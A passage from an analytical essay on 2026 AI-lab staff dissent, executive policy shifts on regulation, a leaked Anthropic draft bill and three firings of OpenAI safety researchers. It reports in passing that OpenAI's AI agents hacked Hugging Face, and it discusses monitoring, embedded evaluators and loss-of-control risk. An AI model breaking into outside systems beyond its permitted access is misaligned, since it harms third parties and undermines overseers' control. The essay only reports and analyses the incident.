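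Coxon's demand was also vaguer than Hitzig's. OpenAI could have accepted or rejected Hitzig's proposal for an independent overseer of its ads, and outsiders could have checked the result. Anthropic could respond to Coxon by supporting regulation, delaying one model or spending more on safety, and still be racing its competitors. Coxon did have the support of colleagues, whereas none of Hitzig's visibly backed her, though her demand was specific enough for them to organise around.

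Coxon's timing made the publicity more awkward for Anthropic. A company that lists its shares in the United States must tell investors about its main risks in a document called an S-1. The investor Azeem Azhar wrote that extinction "better appear" in Anthropic's S-1 if the company was honest, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. Hubinger's post made omitting that risk more dangerous, because a shareholder who later sued could quote Anthropic's own head of alignment science. However, disclosing a risk is far easier than removing it, and investors may buy the shares regardless.

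Politicians also reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and the former British minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty. Sanders had already been campaigning for AI regulation, so Coxon mainly gave him new evidence and a large audience.

### What gives researchers leverage

Competition for the most sought-after AI researchers pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). These researchers can also negotiate favourable vesting terms for their shares, and their employers let them speak unusually freely on X. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

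That remark describes a kind of leverage that was missing in February, when Dimitri Zabelin saw little sign that investors worried about safety. Investors who believe that a reckless policy will drive away the people who build the models have a financial reason to oppose it, whatever they think about the risk to humanity. Curi also reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a new deal with the Pentagon.

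Few employees have this kind of bargaining power, and it may not last. Axios reported that some researchers worry AI will automate more of their work and make them easier to replace. That worry gives them a reason to use any influence they have over company policy soon, but also to earn as much as possible while the offers are still good.

On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. Curi presented the firings as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets, but the firings may have made other employees more cautious about sharing evidence that would support a protest.

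### Shares and rival job offers

High pay strengthens a researcher's threat to leave by showing how expensive a replacement would be, but it also means the researcher loses more by leaving. Someone with $40 million of shares vesting evenly over four years would give up $30 million by resigning after one year. If the protest slowed the company down, the shares already vested might lose value too.

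Employees of a private company also can't sell their vested shares on a stock exchange. By August, OpenAI had bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier sales, but this time OpenAI used its own money. It had been planning the purchase since its March funding round, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*, so the purchase was not a response to the summer's unrest.

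The purchase could have strengthened or weakened staff leverage. An employee who has just sold $5 million of shares can afford to resign on principle, and former employees could sell too, so leaving did not automatically exclude them. But employees could now also sell some of their shares without quitting, and those who still held shares had a reason to want a successful listing. Because company-run sales were the main way to sell before that listing, employees had another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

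Anthropic's staff seemed to be counting on a listing as well. Earlier in the year, investors had offered to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares, but employees sold less. 金融界 suggested that some expected a better price after the company went public. Any who kept shares for that reason stood to lose money if the company slowed down and investors marked down its value.

A job offer from a rival makes resigning easier, but whether it helps a protest depends on what the protesters want. If OpenAI's researchers had moved to Anthropic because of the ads, OpenAI would have lost staff to its closest competitor and could have won some back by changing its policy. Someone who wants the whole industry to slow down achieves much less by moving, because the same work continues at another lab. Coxon had already moved once. When he concluded that neither company was acting responsibly, he left the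 industry, which few of his colleagues could do without giving up both their income and their field.

### Why people stay

On 5 October, New York Magazine published its interviews with Coxon and seven other people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in various years. Huxiu's account suggests that most knew about the dangers of AI when they joined, but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

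Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years, including time on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. In his view, OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and portrayed its competitors as irresponsible. Both accounts gave employees a reason to keep building. An employee who accepts Anthropic's account may see resigning as irresponsible, since it would help a more dangerous company win.

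Daniel Kokotajlo said companies usually justify building something dangerous by promising to use the power they gain for good later. He called this a kind of moral debt and said a company can keep putting off the good it promised for as long as it has competitors. He had tried to change OpenAI from within, but found that its leaders would listen, agree and then do nothing. He left in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, but in the end he kept his shares.

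Coxon gave a less calculated reason for staying, which is that people at a lab can watch the next model being trained. This makes them feel a little safer and less powerless, even if they have no say over what happens to it. At Anthropic, he said, employees argued at length about the dangers and would readily take less interesting jobs for the sake of the mission. That openness gives dissenters a hearing, but it may also make them less likely to leave, because a company that discusses the dangers can seem to be dealing with them.

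David Robinson had left by the time the interviews appeared. Huxiu's account of them does not describe him, but he had published his own essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants, where one person's mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster. After three and a half years and twelve safety reports for major models, he wrote that he and his colleagues had been too busy with each launch to think much about fundamental change.

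The people New York Magazine interviewed wanted different things, so a company could satisfy one of them without satisfying the rest. Miles Brundage had founded an organisation, AVERI, to audit AI companies independently. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was more concerned about making job losses less painful, and others objected to military work. Coxon told the magazine that he had known he wanted no part in what was coming, and that he would quit and probably tell people why, but had no idea what to do after that.

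## What AI companies changed in autumn 2026, and whether their staff caused it

By the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies Coxon had accused of racing, were asking for stricter rules on AI. OpenAI's president had stopped funding a political group that opposed such rules. None of these changes concerned advertising, which OpenAI was still expanding.

| Change | Date | Reason given | Who had already asked | Cost to the company |
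|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman drops a second $25 million political donation | Told staff in June; press reported it on 30 September | It had become a distraction for staff | OpenAI employees and outside critics | None; the money was his |
| OpenAI backs bills in Illinois and California | By early October | What it was seeing in its own technology | Some of its researchers | Compliance, if the bills became law |
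| Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown and promises to let evaluators into Anthropic | September | AI progress had sped up | More than 1,100 lab employees had asked for the means to slow down | Access for outsiders; slower development only if others joined in |
| Anthropic agrees to revise its draft federal bill | By 20 October | To address specific concerns | Safety advocates outside the company | None yet |
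| Amodei proposes five principles for federal law | 30 November | AI progress had sped up | Outside critics and, in general terms, lab employees | Delays to new models, if Congress acts |

Staff could have caused a change only if they asked for it before the company decided on it. A change is stronger evidence of staff leverage if the company gave something up to make it.

### Brockman's donation

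Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. The group had said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million in two equal parts, but the second, due in the first quarter of 2026, never arrived. The New York Times reported on 30 September that the couple had pulled out, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

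Months earlier, in a Slack message in June, Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he felt terrible about how the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had no plans to give more "at this time". Employees had been criticising the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. According to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview of a company blog post on 1 June. The published post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, said that OpenAI had not given money to any super PAC and that employees who made donations spoke only for themselves. Brockman sent his message ten days after the post appeared.

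The order of events fits Lovely's headline fairly well, since staff complained first and Brockman gave their distraction as a reason. The dates also rule out several other explanations. OpenAI did not disclose until 21 July that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Coxon resigned in September. More than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the group's money, but *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) dates their letter to September too.

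Staff were probably not the only cause, though. Brockman also complained that the group kept "reflecting on the company", which suggests he was worried about OpenAI's public reputation. He had missed the first-quarter date before he wrote to staff, and in a May interview he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. A rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI.

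Seven OpenAI employees gave that rival more than $215,000, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. The donations became public in mid-July, so they are unlikely to explain what Brockman wrote in June, but they may have made it more awkward for him to start giving again. They totaled less than 1% of what he had already given to the other side.

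The decision cost OpenAI nothing and saved the Brockmans $25 million. It did little to weaken Leading the Future, which had announced more than $100 million in backing and had received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group had already campaigned successfully against the congressional candidate Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who wanted stricter AI rules. OpenAI itself kept fighting over data centres, which affect its business more directly. Yildirim reported that it was backing a new organisation that would try to prevent local bans on building them.

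Nobody is known to have resigned over the donation. The employees who objected kept their jobs and protested, which Hirschman called "voice". The executive they protested against could satisfy them without hurting the company.

### What Axios reported

On 2 October, Curi reported in Axios that a small group of elite researchers had gained "extraordinary influence" at OpenAI and other leading companies. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill requiring independent audits.

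An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that there was a lot of internal debate but said that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology".

Both sides had reasons to tell the story as they did. Researchers who spent months arguing for regulation would like to think they succeeded, and OpenAI would invite more pressure if it admitted giving in to them. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company. That supports the employees' account, but the source was complaining about OpenAI and may have exaggerated. A White House official called the company an incredible partner.

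The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI's executives learn what its models can do largely from the people who build and test them. If researchers see a model behave dangerously and persuade their managers to support audits, both explanations are true. To tell them apart, we would want to know whether executives saw the same test results but resisted audits until staff objected. Curi's sources described that kind of conflict in general terms, without tying a particular argument to either bill.

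No prominent researcher is known to have threatened to leave OpenAI over the Illinois or California bill, although Curi's investor thought chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits had chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He wrote that once a few had done so, "other companies become much more interested" in the practice, almost always.

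If that is right, refusing a job and explaining why can change a company's incentives, perhaps more effectively than resigning from it. Amodei has an interest in the claim, because it presents Anthropic's success as good for the whole industry, and he did not name a practice that a rival had copied. Hitzig's move to Anthropic is a small counterexample, because OpenAI kept expanding its ads after she joined a company without them. However, she is only one economist, while the claim is about "a few candidates", and OpenAI expected far more money from advertising than most safety practices would cost it.

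The two bills were probably much cheaper. If independent audits cost OpenAI $50 million a year, that would be about 0.14% of the $35 billion in revenue it projected for 2026. The larger risk is that an auditor finds a problem and delays a valuable model. But a law would expose competitors to the same risk, so OpenAI would not fall behind simply by accepting it.

The timing makes resignations an unlikely cause of the Illinois decision. Illinois adopted SB 315, an audit and transparency law, in July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that month. If this was the bill OpenAI backed, the company backed it before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's late endorsement in California is weak evidence that it changed its mind, because a company that waits can see what the final bill requires and whether it is likely to pass.

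Miles Brundage's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 may have mattered more, though only indirectly. He then founded the auditing organisation AVERI and helped make the case for independent audits. By September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, was telling reporters that the company supported two bipartisan bills to require such audits, Yildirim reported. There is no public evidence that Brundage changed OpenAI's position.

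### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*.

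Staff had asked for something similar first, in the 28 July statement "Pacing the Frontier", which the essay's title echoes. But Amodei had signed that statement himself. The other signatories may have helped him by showing that researchers at rival companies shared his view, though that would not have forced him to adopt it.

Coxon resigned in the same month the essay appeared, but Amodei had publicly supported the aim of pacing AI development six weeks before Coxon left. Coxon's posts are therefore a poor explanation for Amodei's basic position, though they may have affected the essay's timing or tone, or won it more readers.

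Musk's support for a slowdown is weak evidence that staff pressure was not the main cause. There had been no comparable staff campaign for one at his company, xAI. Most of its founders had left by then, but those who gave reasons had not asked for a slowdown. If staff pressure were the main cause, Musk should have been less willing to join in than the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence is weak because Musk gave up little by endorsing a slowdown and had warned about the dangers of AI for years.

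Anthropic promised to carry out the first of the three steps alone, and by late November, according to Amodei, it had begun working with embedded evaluators. This was the most substantial thing either company did that autumn. An evaluator with an employee's access can learn commercial secrets, notice problems the company would rather fix quietly, and contradict its public claims. Anthropic could still choose the evaluators and the terms, and no law prevented it from ending the arrangement.

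The other two steps depended on governments and competitors, and until one of them acted, the only burden on Anthropic was some legal trouble. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors.

### The bill that leaked

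Anthropic had been showing a few congressional offices a draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

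Suppose tests show that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. The possible harm is enormous, but a company's lawyers could argue that it is not "imminent", and the government might lose in court.

The draft would also override some state AI laws. A single national rule would be cheaper for Anthropic to follow than several state ones, and it could prevent states from passing stricter rules later.

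In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, and that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the draft reflected proposals the company had been promoting since June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, added that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino wrote that the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language". Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but found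 it unsatisfying. He accepted that a company will ask Congress for less than its ideal law, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered these terms as a starting point as late as September.

Cimino has a point, since turning an essay into a bill takes time. But the draft is better evidence of Anthropic's incentives than the essay, because the company was privately circulating it to people who could make it law. Anthropic's lobbyists were proposing limits on the government's power to stop a model while its chief executive was publicly calling for a slowdown.

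By 20 October, four days after the leak, Anthropic had said it would revise its leaked AI safety bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This was the fastest change of the autumn. The visible pressure came from safety advocates outside the company, and Stanciuc quoted the phrase "viscerally angry" from the reaction. Like OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements in 2024, the change followed the exposure of a specific document and cost the company no current revenue.

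### The November proposals

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He wanted the government to be able to block risky training, and suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He still opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

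Like the joint pause that the July signatories had in mind, such a wait would hurt a lab much less if its rivals had to wait too. If two equal labs each need six months to build a new generation of models, a 90-day wait between generations would raise that to nine months. If both labs wait, each finishes two generations in 18 months and neither gains on the other. If only one waits, its rival finishes three in that time.

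These proposals went well beyond the draft that had leaked six weeks earlier. Anthropic may have planned some of the difference, since Cimino had said in October that the company was working on the pacing ideas. The backlash over the draft, the Democrats' midterm victory and a public statement attacking the company also came between the two documents. No prominent resignation from Anthropic in those weeks is known to have included a call for a stronger bill.

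Amodei said his own reason was that "everything is happening faster" and AI was passing human abilities in one field after another. OpenAI had told Axios something similar.

The proposals may never burden Anthropic. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they had received a chilly reception outside the company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape rules for its own benefit. Large labs can afford risk assessments and evaluators more easily than small ones. But the speed limits would most restrict companies close to building self-improving AI, including Anthropic, so Sacks's objection fits that part of the plan less well.

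Amodei's essay also listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards the same principles. Those steps are better evidence of the company's incentives than its requests to Congress, because it took them without waiting for its rivals. Amodei hoped to formalise them over time, so in November Anthropic could still reverse them fairly easily.

### Other explanations

AI was advancing faster, so the reason OpenAI and Amodei gave was not just an excuse. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Faster progress also explains why several companies changed their positions within a few weeks of one another, whatever their staff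 were doing. It does not explain Brockman's decision, which concerned a political group rather than the technology.

Security incidents also pushed the companies to change. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could no longer treat a loss of control as a purely theoretical problem. Lehane said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks. The employees' statement on pacing came a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the incident may have prompted both the staff and the executives to act. In that case, staff pressure would look more influential than it was because it came first.

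The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry, begun in the summer, into possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The companies may have known about the inquiry before the public did, so it could have influenced them in September. A company under investigation has an extra reason to look responsible and to say it welcomes oversight. Neither company cited the inquiry as a reason for its change of policy.

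Lawsuits by US states are a weaker explanation. Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The later suits came after OpenAI had backed the audit bills, and they mostly concerned harm to people using ChatGPT, especially children. Supporting audits for catastrophic risks would do little to settle such claims. The states also had not sued Anthropic.

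The November midterms came too late to have directly caused Brockman's decision in June or Amodei's first essay, but companies plan for elections. Curi's sources said in early October that executives had adapted to growing political backlash, and that companies regarded some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it. Politics is a better explanation for the essay of 30 November, because by then Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton wrote that they could push through a law even if the White House was unenthusiastic.

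In late September, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary safety pledge with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Amodei wrote that the pledge recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. A company that had signed it gave up less by supporting an audit law, because it had already accepted part of the principle.

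On this evidence, faster progress and the July incident were probably the main reasons the companies changed their positions on safety, while politics affected how and when they presented them. Employees who stayed deserve much of the credit for Brockman's retreat and perhaps some for OpenAI's support of the state bills. The evidence is weakest for the resignations of 2026. Coxon's helped keep the subject in the news, but every change with a clear date either began before he left or has a more direct explanation.

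### What Anthropic did not give up

In February 2026, the month Hitzig and Sharma left their companies, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have bound it even if its rivals carried on. By November, it was asking for a law that would slow every leading company. Both decisions fit a company that is willing to be careful but unwilling to fall behind. Its incentive to keep up with rivals apparently did not change between February and November, although what it said about the speed of AI did.

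Amodei would dispute this. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices. The argument is coherent, but it makes staying ahead part of the safety plan. A company that accepts it will find a reason to keep developing stronger models in almost any conditions. Amodei did set one limit, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

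Anthropic also continued to prepare its share listing. In an amended filing on 10 November, it told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. This is some evidence that a listing can force a company to be more open about danger. But the company was also asking people to buy shares whose value depended on those models.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported the statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist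 Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster. The signatories agreed that Anthropic was inconsistent but may have disagreed about what it should do.

Coxon had made much the same accusation in September. The statement suggests that his complaint had spread well beyond the labs, or that others had come to it independently. It doesn't show that Anthropic had lost customers or investors. The company's willingness to let evaluators in still counts in its favour, because a firm that cared only about speed would have had little reason to do so.

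### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At about the time Brockman's retreat became public, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

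Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He said the company told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

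Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

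On 8 October they published a four-page letter denying that they had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". They feared that OpenAI would use the affair to limit outside auditors, and urged it to keep its promise to let those auditors work inside the company.

The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. Korbak and Wang both confirm that OpenAI gave them reasons connected with information, though they thought those reasons unfair. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations. The Straits Times noted that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, but so had many colleagues who kept their jobs. There was similar uncertainty in the earlier dispute over Ryan Beiermeister,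 whom OpenAI fired after she had opposed adult mode.

The dismissals limit what one can conclude from Curi's account of powerful researchers. OpenAI evidently thought it could manage without these three during a safety crisis, and it accepted the bad publicity that followed.

Their case also matters for the audits and embedded evaluators that both companies had begun to support. An outside evaluator needs to know which tests went badly and where to find the results, and learns much of this by talking to staff. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". If her colleagues believe her, auditors could get every document they request from OpenAI and still learn less than they would have from Korbak.
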